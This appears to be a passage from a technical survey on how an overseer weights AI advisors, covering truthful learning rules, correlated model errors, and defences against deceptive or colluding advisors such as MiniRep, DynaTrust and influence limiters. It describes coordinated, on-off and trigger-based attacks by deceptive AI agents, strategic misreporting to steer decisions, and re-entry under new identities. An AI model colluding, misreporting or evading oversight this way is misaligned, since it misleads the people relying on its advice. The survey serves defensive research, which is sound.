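With full feedback, WSU's regret is at most 2√(T ln K) for K advisors and T rounds. For two advisors and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 167, compared with 59 for Hedge if the advisors are honest. The gap can be larger when the overseer averages forecasts and uses the Brier score, because a well-tuned Hedge then has a regret bound that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. Freeman and colleagues left open whether a truthful rule can match that.

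For partial feedback, they proposed WSU-UX, which consults an advisor at random in a small share of rounds. It estimates losses by dividing the consulted advisor's loss by the probability of consulting that advisor, then applies the same update. Its regret is at most 2(4T)^(2/3)(K ln K)^(1/3). In the same example, this bound is about 2,600, compared with about 310 for a standard rule with honest advisors.

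### Tests on football forecasts

Freeman and colleagues tested the rules on two seasons of a contest run by the news site FiveThirtyEight, in which people gave probabilities for National Football League games. Each season had 267 games and more than 15,000 participants, but only 302 people in the first season and 375 in the second forecast every game. The researchers drew random groups from the people who forecast every game and ran each rule 50 times per group.

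WSU did almost exactly as well as the most similar non-truthful rule, which multiplies each weight by 1 − ηℓ and then rescales. Hedge did better than both. With partial feedback, WSU-UX did only slightly worse than the standard rule, a much smaller gap than the bounds would lead us to expect.

Every rule received the same recorded forecasts, so these tests measure what an overseer loses by using a truthful update. Measuring how much the overseer gains from more honest reports would require advisors that know the rule and respond to it.

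In a separate simulation, the chance of each event rose from 40% to 60% halfway through 2,500 rounds, so a different group of advisors became the best. ELF-X, a lottery-based rule that had been slower to favour the original best group, then briefly did better than WSU and Hedge. None of these rules was designed to adapt to such a change.

### Closing the gap with partial feedback

WSU-UX's weaker guarantee reflects a limitation of the rule itself. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024) proved in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* that for any choice of settings, some sequence of losses causes regret of order T^(2/3) in a long enough run. Their result left open whether a different truthful rule could do better.

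Zimmert and Marinov (2024) showed in *Incentive-compatible Bandits* that one can. They explain the problem by comparing the two updates. A linear update is close to Hedge's exponential one only when the estimated losses are small. If the overseer consults an advisor with probability 0.01, a loss of 1 becomes an estimate of 100, and the approximation is poor. Their first remedy multiplies the loss by

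1 − η / (probability of consulting the advisor)

before the division. The multiplier doesn't depend on the report, so honesty is still best, and regret falls to the order of √(KT log K).

Their second rule, LB-Prod, avoids the division. It takes weight from the consulted advisor in proportion to its loss, then shares that weight among all the advisors in proportion to the squares of their weights. Suppose three advisors have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first has a loss of 1. With η at 0.1, it gives up 0.05 and gets 0.033 back, so the new weights are 0.483, 0.312 and 0.205. The regret bound for two advisors and 10,000 rounds is about 1,235, less than half that of WSU-UX.

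### Advisors that look further ahead

These rules make honesty best for an advisor that considers only its next weight, but a provider probably cares about months of business. Under WSU, an advisor that looks further ahead can gain by shading its reports slightly. In one of Freeman and colleagues' examples, an advisor that believes 0.7 can raise its expected weight two rounds later by reporting a little less. Even with η at 0.5, its best report is about 0.694, which raises that expected weight by about four millionths.

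Frongillo and colleagues showed that Hedge itself is nearly truthful at a low learning rate, because rescaling the weights then changes them little and each new weight is almost a linear function of the score. With the Brier score and η below ¼, any report more than 4η from an advisor's belief is worse for that advisor than some other report, whatever the other advisors do. This holds for any combination of future rounds the advisor cares about.

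With K advisors and T rounds, the overseer's regret, measured against the best advisor's beliefs, is provably at most 2√(10 T ln K). For two advisors and 10,000 rounds, the required learning rate is 0.0026, advisors' reports stay within about one percentage point of their beliefs, and regret is at most 527. But advisors may still waste effort looking for small advantages from misreporting.

Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) achieved exact truthfulness for far-sighted advisors in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*. Before each decision, their rule, FPL-ELF,

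1. draws one advisor at random for every past round;
2. gives that advisor a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ℓ, where ℓ is its loss in that round;
3. follows the advisor with the fewest points, breaking ties at random.

It repeats all the draws for the next decision. An advisor's report affects only that advisor's chance of a penalty point for that round, so the advisor has the best chance of being selected in every later round if it makes the report with the lowest expected loss.

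The rule uses only one advisor's loss from each round, so it learns slowly when there are many advisors. Its regret is of order √(KT) log T, while the best order for honest advisors is √(T ln K). Komiyama and colleagues suspect that every exactly truthful rule of this kind must have a factor of √K in its regret, but haven't proved it. Using every advisor's loss in each round would be faster, but they show that the rule would then no longer be truthful.

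The table compares the guarantees for two advisors and 10,000 rounds.

| Rule | Feedback | Rounds ahead the advisor considers | Reports | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Full | Not considered | Assumed honest | 59 |
| WSU | Full | One | Honest | 167 |
| Hedge, η = 0.0026 | Full | Any | Within 0.011 of belief | 527 |
| FPL-ELF | Full | Any | Honest | Order √(KT) log T |
| LB-Prod | Partial | One | Honest | 1,235 |
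| WSU-UX | Partial | One | Honest | 2,608 |
| FPL-ELF-ε | Partial | Any | Honest | Order T^(2/3) K^(1/3) log T |

Komiyama and colleagues' version for partial feedback, FPL-ELF-ε, learns only from randomly chosen rounds. If the overseer can get one extra, randomly chosen report in every round, regret is again of order √(KT) log T.

Some overseers consult several advisors at once. In *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, Sadeghi and Fazel (2023) point out that treating every possible group as a separate advisor soon becomes impractical, since there are more than two million ways to choose 5 advisors from 50. They instead add random noise to each advisor's total loss and consult the advisors with the lowest results. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often than the bell curve, advisors do best by reporting something close to what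 they believe. Bell-shaped noise doesn't guarantee this.

### Truthfulness when the best advisor changes

All these bounds compare the overseer with the best single advisor. No published result appears to combine truthfulness with a bound on tracking regret.

For advisors that look one round ahead, the two can be combined by adding fixed share's redistribution step to WSU:

new wᵢ = (1 − σ) × (weight after WSU) + σ/K.

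An advisor can't change σ/K, so it still does best by reporting what it believes. Freeman and colleagues make the same point about the random consultations in WSU-UX.

Their regret proof also extends to this rule. Take any stretch of rounds in which the benchmark sequence follows one advisor. That advisor starts the stretch with a weight of at least σ/K and can't finish above 1, which limits how far its total loss can be below the overseer's. Adding these limits over all the stretches gives a tracking regret of at most

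C/η + ηT,

where C is the same cost of switching as in the bound for fixed share. With the best η, as long as it is no more than one half, the bound is 2√(CT), about 2.8 times the bound for fixed share. For two advisors, 20,000 rounds and one switch, it allows a regret of about 992 instead of 351.

Redistribution does change incentives in other ways, because fixed share keeps an advisor's weight from falling to almost nothing. Hedge's reward for misreporting therefore still matters after an advisor has had a long bad record. Suppose A has a weight of 0.9 and reports a probability of 0.9, while B has a weight of 0.1 and believes the probability is 0.7. With η at 0.5, B does best by reporting about 0.66, which is further from A's report than B's true belief is.

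Redistribution also reduces a report's effect on later weights. Apart from the effect of later scores, a gain or loss in weight is multiplied by 1 − σ each round. It halves in about 138 rounds when σ is 0.005, and in fewer than 7 when σ is 0.1. An advisor with some other reason to misreport therefore loses less future influence by doing so.

Resetting the weights after an alarm might reward misreporting, because an advisor's own reports can trigger or prevent the alarm. Resetting them on dates fixed in advance avoids this problem, because no advisor can change the dates.

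Drift causes a more serious problem for guarantees that far-sighted advisors will report exactly what they believe. Komiyama and colleagues assume that each advisor considers rounds independent, so it doesn't expect a rival's performance in one round to predict its performance in later ones. Suppose A reports 0.9, and B believes that a wrong forecast from A would mean A has declined and will keep doing badly. If A is right, B has little chance of overtaking it, whatever B reports. B's chance of overtaking A therefore depends mainly on scoring well if A is wrong, so B may report a probability close to zero even if it believes 0.5. Advisors that expect drift will often have beliefs like B's. WSU's guarantee for advisors that look one round ahead doesn't need the independence assumption.

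### Advisors that care about the decision

The theorems also assume that advisors value weight for its own sake and have fixed beliefs. They don't model how much research an advisor does or whether it revises its forecast after learning what its rivals think.

An advisor that cares about the overseer's decision may misreport even if it wants that decision to be right. Suppose the overseer averages five forecasts with equal weights. One advisor believes 0.5 and expects the other four to report 0.4. To bring the average to 0.5, it has to report 0.9. Under WSU with η at 0.5, this lowers its expected weight by only 0.013, which it may accept.

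Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) study a similar situation in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*. A client receives a recommendation from an advisor and, with probability p, also asks a personal AI such as ChatGPT. The client then averages the available recommendations with its own initial estimate. The advisor can predict what the personal AI will say but doesn't know whether the client will ask. It wants the client's decision to be as close as possible to a target r, which may be the truth. Its best recommendation is

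r + (r − client's initial estimate)/a + Δ × (r − personal AI's recommendation),

where a is the client's trust in the advisor relative to its own estimate. The number Δ measures how strongly the advisor pushes against the personal AI:

Δ = (1 + 1/a) × pt / ((1 − p)(1 + t)² + p),

where t is the weight of the personal AI divided by the combined weight of the advisor and the client's own estimate.

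Suppose the true value and the client's initial estimate are both 100, and the personal AI's estimate is 80. The client gives equal weight to each estimate it has, so a is 1 and t is ½. It asks the personal AI half the time. The advisor's best recommendation is about 106. The client then decides on 103 if it doesn't ask and 95 if it does, for an average squared error of 15.4, compared with 22.2 if the advisor honestly recommended 100. If the advisor knew that the client would ask, it would recommend 120, and the client would decide on exactly 100.

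The remaining error comes from not knowing whether the client will ask, so it disappears when p is 0 or 1. Counteraction is strongest at an intermediate level of trust in the personal AI. If the client trusts it very little, the advisor has little to correct, and if the client trusts it almost completely, the advisor has little influence.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an experiment in which 69 people forecast quantities such as applications to a city grant programme. In one comparison, the main advisor counteracted the personal AI's error by erring by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the average of their recommendations was correct. Participants' average error was 24.9, compared with 30.3 when the main advisor didn't adjust its recommendation. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher, so the experiment doesn't establish that counteraction helped. In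 earlier rounds with both recommendations, participants gave about 35% of the weight to their own initial forecasts, 37% to the main advisor and 28% to the personal AI. With those weights, the two errors wouldn't fully cancel. The researchers also used the correct answers to construct the recommendations, which a real advisor couldn't do.

This behaviour makes the record misleading. An advisor that knows the answer is 100 but recommends 106 looks less accurate than it is, and if the overseer lowered its weight, it would need an even larger adjustment next time. The overseer can reduce the incentive by penalising inaccurate reports more heavily. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model with a penalty for departing from a reference recommendation, a penalty of 0.18 times the squared departure from 100 would halve the adjustment in the example, so the advisor would recommend 103 instead of 106. Hiding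 the weights and the other advisors' reports also helps, because the advisor then can't work out how far to shift its answer.

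## Weighting advisors that share errors or act together

Advisors' errors can be correlated even when the advisors can't see one another's answers, because several may run on the same model, have learned from similar data, or be under one operator's control. Most of the rules described so far score each advisor separately, so the advisors' records don't show how the group will perform.

Suppose three advisors each get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and the overseer follows the majority. How many the overseer gets right depends on how the advisors' mistakes overlap.

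| How the mistakes overlap | Questions the majority gets right |
|---|---|
| No two advisors miss the same question | 100 |
| They err independently | about 90 |
| All three miss the same 20 questions | 80 |
| Each pair misses 10 questions that the other advisor gets right | 70 |

The advisors' individual records are identical in all four cases, so the overseer has to store which advisors were wrong in the same round to tell the cases apart. It can't do this with partial feedback, because it never scores two advisors on the same question.

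An overseer that ignores shared errors can become badly overconfident. The vote weight ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is an advisor's accuracy, is meant for advisors whose errors are independent. An advisor with 75% accuracy gets a weight of 1.1. If three copies of that advisor agree, their weights add up to 3.3, which corresponds to a probability of 96%, but the answer is still right only 75% of the time.

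Copies do less damage under Hedge, which sets weights from losses and doesn't count agreement as evidence. Three copies of a model together start with three times the weight of a single advisor, and they keep that ratio as long as its losses equal theirs. With a learning rate of 0.5, a better advisor outweighs all three copies combined once it has made three fewer mistakes than each of them. If all advisors always had equal weight, the copies would keep their extra influence permanently.

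### How much a tenth advisor adds

Suppose N advisors make numerical errors that average zero, each with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ (rho). The variance of the sum of the errors consists of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ².

Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides the variance by N², which gives

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

Adding advisors shrinks the term that contains N, but the variance never falls below ρσ². The table shows the variance of the average when σ² is 1.

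| Advisors | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.360 | 0.680 |
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.289 | 0.644 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.280 | 0.640 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.200 | 0.600 |

With independent errors, the tenth advisor reduces the variance by 10%. At a correlation of 0.6, it reduces the variance by less than 1%.

The *effective number* of advisors is the number of independent advisors that would give the same variance:

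N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

At a correlation of 0.6, ten advisors are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no number of advisors is worth more than 1.7.

A less accurate advisor can therefore be the better addition. Suppose the overseer has one advisor with an error variance of 1. Averaging it with another of the same variance and an error correlation of 0.8 gives a variance of 0.90. Averaging it with one that has a variance of 1.3 but a correlation of only 0.2 gives 0.69.

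### How similar language models' mistakes are

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for independent judges with the same error patterns. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Ambiguous sentences explain only part of the correlation, since the panel was equivalent to just 2.7 independent judges on items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

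Weighting the models by accuracy raised the panel's score only to 72.2%. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

Forecasts can be even more similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. At the average of 0.77, the three models together provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of this correlation probably comes from chance in the events themselves, which affects every model's error.

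Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may make little difference. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

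p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two advisors each have a 20% error rate, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both accept an error from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces that chance to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts of 15 open-weight models from the models' internal activity and found correlations of 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Both models accepted an error 9.8% of the time in same-family pairs and 8.9% of the time in different-family pairs. With another way of reading the verdicts, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

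Many of the models in these studies are now old, but the errors of newer models are not necessarily more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike.

The overseer can find some shared errors without verified outcomes. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. This check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so passing it doesn't show that the models are right.

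### MiniRep's defences against coordinated advice

Deceptive advisors under common control can choose when to be wrong together. If the overseer gets verified outcomes, Hedge's guarantee still holds because it requires only one good advisor. With ten advisors and 1,000 rounds, the guarantee allows about 34 more mistakes than the best advisor makes, even if the other nine work together. Coordination is more dangerous when the overseer has no verified outcomes and treats agreement as a sign of accuracy.

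Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, designed a weighting method for this situation. For each question, it

1. rates every answer before the vote, using agreement among the advisors and a small language model trained to recognise correct answers;
2. looks for signs of manipulation, such as an instruction to the other advisors or a false claim that they agree, and can flag up to three of ten advisors;
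3. combines these checks with each advisor's record;
4. limits the total weight of each *clone group*, a set of advisors that run on the same underlying model;
5. selects seven of the ten advisors, from at least three clone groups if possible, and combines their answers;
6. updates the records.

Step 3 multiplies an advisor's historical weight by

exp(3(q − q̃) − 8r),

where q is the quality rating of its current answer, q̃ is the median rating and r is a risk score. A flagged answer has a risk score of at least 0.9 and loses almost all its weight. Step 4 limits a group of m advisors to the largest weight of any member times

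1 + 0.15(√m − 1).

Three equally weighted copies therefore get a combined weight of 1.11 times that of one copy, instead of three times. The effective-number formula gives the same total for three advisors with an error correlation of about 0.85. The limit suits near-identical copies but would be too strict for different models from the same company.

Suppose three deceptive advisors have historical weights of 1 each, while seven honest advisors on different models have 0.3 each. The deceptive advisors would win a vote by 3 to 2.1. If the current check rates their answer 0.3 below the median and the honest answers at the median, the deceptive advisors' total falls to 1.2 and they lose. If all three run on the same model, the clone limit alone reduces their total to 1.11.

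The records also change faster after bad answers than after good ones, much as in TrustGuard. A flagged advisor has its weight divided by 50 for at least the next three questions. Its record of suspicious behaviour fades faster after three good answers in a row.

### How MiniRep performed

Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten advisors, three of them deceptive, on 100 tasks from each of three datasets. The tasks were identifying the emotions expressed in short texts (GoEmotions), solving competition mathematics problems (MATH) and writing Python programs (HumanEval Pro). The advisors ran on seven models, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi.

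The researchers used four compositions: all strong models, seven strong and three weak advisors, all weak models, and a random mixture. The deceptive advisors were among the highest-ranked models, among the lowest-ranked, or in one of two random sets of positions. The seven attacks were:

| Attack | What the deceptive advisors do |
|---|---|
| Random coordinated | All give the same randomly chosen wrong answer |
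| Optimised coordinated | Search for the wrong answer likely to affect the result most |
| Diverse collusion | Support the same wrong conclusion in different ways |
| On-off | Behave well for 30 tasks, then attack on every task |
| Adaptive | Behave well for 30 tasks, then let only some members attack at a time |
| Arithmetic | Change one operation in an honest answer |
| Boundary value | Change one limit or number in an honest answer |

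This gives 112 combinations per dataset. The researchers compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including majority voting and Beta counts without forgetting. The table shows average scores in percent, with the best of the other methods chosen separately for each column.

| | Best rival, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best rival, under attack | MiniRep, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions, all labels correct | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
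| GoEmotions, partial credit | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |
| MATH | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| HumanEval Pro | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |

MiniRep's clear success was on MATH, where it beat every rival in 84 of the 112 combinations, though with only weak models its average was slightly lower than that of Beta counts. Its 0.23-point advantage on HumanEval Pro is too small to mean much with 100 tasks, and without an attack it did worse than majority voting.

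MiniRep's lead on MATH was almost the same without an attack (7.5 points) as with one (7.6 points). Attacks lowered MiniRep's score by 4.8 points on average, compared with 0.9 for Beta counts. The rival methods used the same small model's ratings, but only to update their records after each answer. Much of MiniRep's lead may therefore come from checking current answers before the vote, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test the parts separately.

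The flags caught only about 35% of the deceptive answers on MATH and about 10% on HumanEval Pro. The small model rated about 98% of the deceptive answers on MATH as low quality, but it also gave low ratings to about 45% of the other answers, some of which were wrong.

The on-off and adaptive attacks test whether an advisor can exploit a good record. On HumanEval Pro, with seven strong and three weak advisors, MiniRep beat the best rival by 1 to 3 points in five of eight conditions, tied in two and lost one. Under on-off attacks, majority voting scored 45% to 48%, Beta counts 75% to 80%, and MiniRep 81% or 82%, so the simple record kept by Beta counts provided most of the protection. Majority voting probably did so badly because programs counted as agreeing only if they had the same structure, so three identical wrong programs could outvote seven correct ones written differently.

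The tests replayed stored answers without any debate between the advisors, so they don't show how well MiniRep works when deceptive advisors can persuade honest ones.

### When the clone groups are unknown

MiniRep requires information about which advisors run on the same model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a registry could provide this, but a company that resells another company's model might not disclose it.

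Shared mistakes can suggest that two advisors are connected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated a connection. Unrelated models also make the same mistakes, but less often. Kohli notes that on some benchmarks, models choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. At that rate, two advisors would match on at least 19 of 20 shared failures only about once in 2,000 cases. An overseer that sees this much agreement should treat the two as one clone group unless it has evidence that they are separate.

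This method won't detect an operator that deliberately varies its advisors' mistakes or runs them on different models. In one of MiniRep's tests, the three deceptive advisors ran on Qwen-Max, Qwen-Flash and GLM. They belonged to three different clone groups, so no single limit applied to all three.

### Credibility scores from an outside judge

The share of deceptive advisors that an overseer can tolerate depends heavily on where the overseer gets its feedback. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) uses a judge model outside the group, so its method can work even when most advisors are deceptive.

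The judge gives the group's final answer a reward r between −1 and 1, and estimates how much each advisor contributed. The overseer then updates each advisor's credibility:

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × r).

If η is 0.2, an advisor that contributed half of a completely wrong answer loses 10% of its score. When the advisors work separately, the method can instead measure contribution with a *Shapley value*, which averages how much the reward changes when the advisor joins each possible group of the others.

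The main tests used five advisors, three of them deceptive. With Qwen2.5 advisors on school mathematics, the scores raised the coordinator's accuracy from 65% to 75.5%, but majority voting did even better. In another test on mathematics and statistics, the coordinator's accuracy with scores stayed near 31% as the number of deceptive advisors rose from one to four, and without scores it never exceeded 24%. Guessing would get about 25% right, since these questions have four options.

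The method also depends heavily on its judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the much smaller Llama 3.2 cut the Qwen2.5 advisors' accuracy on school mathematics by 54%.

### DynaTrust and its jury of advisors

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) protects teams of coding agents against members that behave well until a trigger appears. A small model screens the instructions that agents send one another and passes doubtful or harmful ones to a jury of other agents. Each juror's vote counts in proportion to its trust score and stated confidence. The verdicts then update Beta counts, which give an unsafe instruction much more weight than a safe one. If an agent's trust falls below 0.3, the system replaces it with a copy that has the same role but none of its memory.

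Across four software frameworks and five language models, DynaTrust blocked an average of 92.4% of attacks, compared with 48.7% for an earlier defence. It wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks, and the teams completed almost as many tasks as they did without protection. Removing agents after a single failure blocked 94.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks.

This tolerance for isolated failures also delays removal. In a trial of 100 turns with 20 attacks, trust in the agent first fell sharply at turn 7, but the system didn't replace it until turn 69. If the fault is in the underlying model rather than the agent's memory, a copy on the same model will have it too. Li and colleagues also assume that most selected jurors are honest, so a coordinated majority of jurors could approve its own instructions.

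### Σ-Mem's record of who is right together

Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, use verified outcomes, as BaRe-Mem does, but they also discount old results and record which advisors tend to be right together. For one type of question, an advisor's record is a fading sum:

new record = γ × old record + η × c,

where c is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and γ (gamma) is a forgetting factor. Σ-Mem replaces the single number with a matrix, so that results on similar questions count more.

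To record relationships between advisors, the method subtracts the group's average c from each advisor's c and multiplies the differences for each pair. If two advisors are right and another is wrong, the product is 0.44 for the two right ones and −0.89 for each of the other pairs. But if all three are wrong, every difference is zero and the method records nothing about their relationship. It therefore misses errors that all the advisors share, which are the most dangerous kind.

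The main tests used three advisors that were good at different subjects, then changed which one was reliable. With the largest change, Σ-Mem raised the accuracy of a small Qwen3 model that chose among them from 46.2% to 71.1%. When the evidence was split evenly between the old pattern and the new one, Σ-Mem lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points for four of the five models tested. The record of relationships usually raised accuracy, by up to 3 points. On six other benchmarks, votes weighted by past reliability were correct about 61% of the time, compared with 59.1% for majority voting. Accuracy improved as the share of questions with verified outcomes rose from 5% to 100%.

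| | Feedback | Deceptive advisors | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniRep | Small model's ratings and agreement between advisors | 3 of 10 | Accuracy of the combined answer |
| Credibility scoring | Outside judge model | Usually 3 of 5, up to 4 of 5 | Accuracy of the combined answer |
| DynaTrust | Screening model and jury of agents | Some of the coding agents; most jurors must be honest | Attacks blocked, false alarms and tasks completed |
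| Σ-Mem | Verified outcomes | No coordinated group tested | Accuracy as the reliable advisor changes |

These results aren't directly comparable because the tasks, attacks and measures differ. Σ-Mem has the most trustworthy feedback, but its tests don't show what share of coordinated deceptive advisors it could tolerate.

### New identities and limits on newcomers

All these records depend on advisors keeping the same identity. An advisor with a bad record can return under a new name. A simple Beta count starts each newcomer at 0.5, so any advisor with a lower estimate benefits from doing this. One operator can also enter many advisors at once (a *Sybil attack*).

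Suppose the overseer gives each newcomer a weight of 0.1 and picks advisors at random according to their weights. A deceptive advisor that gives one wrong answer under each name can cause an average of one extra mistake every ten rounds, as long as it can keep getting new names. Changing the learning rate doesn't help, because the advisor drops each name before the overseer can use its record.

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes an *influence limiter* for websites where people can create fake accounts to promote products. Each contributor starts with a small credit and can change a prediction only to the extent that the credit covers the worst harm the change could do. Once the outcome is known, the credit rises if the change improved the prediction and falls if it made the prediction worse.

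For example, suppose the current forecast is 0.5, the overseer uses the Brier score, and a newcomer with a credit of 0.01 reports 0.9. If the event doesn't happen, moving the forecast to x adds x² − 0.25 to the loss. The newcomer's credit limits this added loss to 0.01, so it can move the forecast only to 0.51. If the event happens, the change improves the score by about 0.01, so the credit roughly doubles. The table shows what happens if the newcomer keeps reporting 0.9, the event happens each time, and every forecast starts at 0.5.

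| Right answers so far | Credit | Forecast after a report of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

If the advisor then reports 0.9 and the event doesn't happen, the loss rises by 0.56 and the advisor's credit falls to 0.07. The harm an advisor does can exceed its earlier help by at most its starting credit, regardless of when it makes its mistakes. The overseer can therefore limit the total net harm from n identities to c by giving each a starting credit of c/n. With a starting credit of 0.01 each, 100 fake identities together can add at most 1 to the total loss, the same as one completely wrong forecast.

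The limiter also reduces the value of copies of an advisor. Once a trusted advisor has moved the forecast to 0.9, a copy that reports 0.9 doesn't change the forecast and earns no credit.

This protection makes the overseer ignore some good advice from honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each newcomer is at most on the order of log(n/c), and that no rule with the same protection can avoid a loss of that order in the worst case. In the example, allowing for 10,000 fake identities instead of 100 would delay full influence by about seven right answers. With no limit on identities, the overseer would have to ignore honest newcomers completely, because it can't tell an informed newcomer from a lucky guesser soon enough.

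The limiter doesn't protect against drift, because an advisor with a long good record can build up enough credit to cover many later mistakes. The overseer can multiply the credit by a forgetting factor each round without weakening the limit on harm. But the overseer shouldn't restore spent credit automatically, because a deceptive advisor could then use the same allowance repeatedly. Fixed share similarly returns weight to every advisor, so an overseer that uses it should control who can join the pool.

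The overseer can also account for stakes by multiplying each loss by the question's stake. A change that could cause a loss of 56 on an important question then requires a credit of 56, so a few routine successes can't give an advisor full influence over that question. However, the calculation counts only the immediate change in the forecast, so it misses harm from a report that misleads advisors who answer later.

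*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* addresses a related problem in which many users decide whether to deal with one another. Its protocol limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user, and the worst-case loss per user doesn't depend on the size of the community. The protocol could help organisations that share records of AI advisors but want different things from them.

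An overseer that chooses its own advisors can limit identities more directly by accepting only providers it has verified and setting one credit limit for each. It can also require providers to disclose the underlying model and announce any replacement. If a provider replaces a model, the overseer can start a new accuracy record but should carry over the provider's remaining credit, so that the update doesn't restore lost credit.
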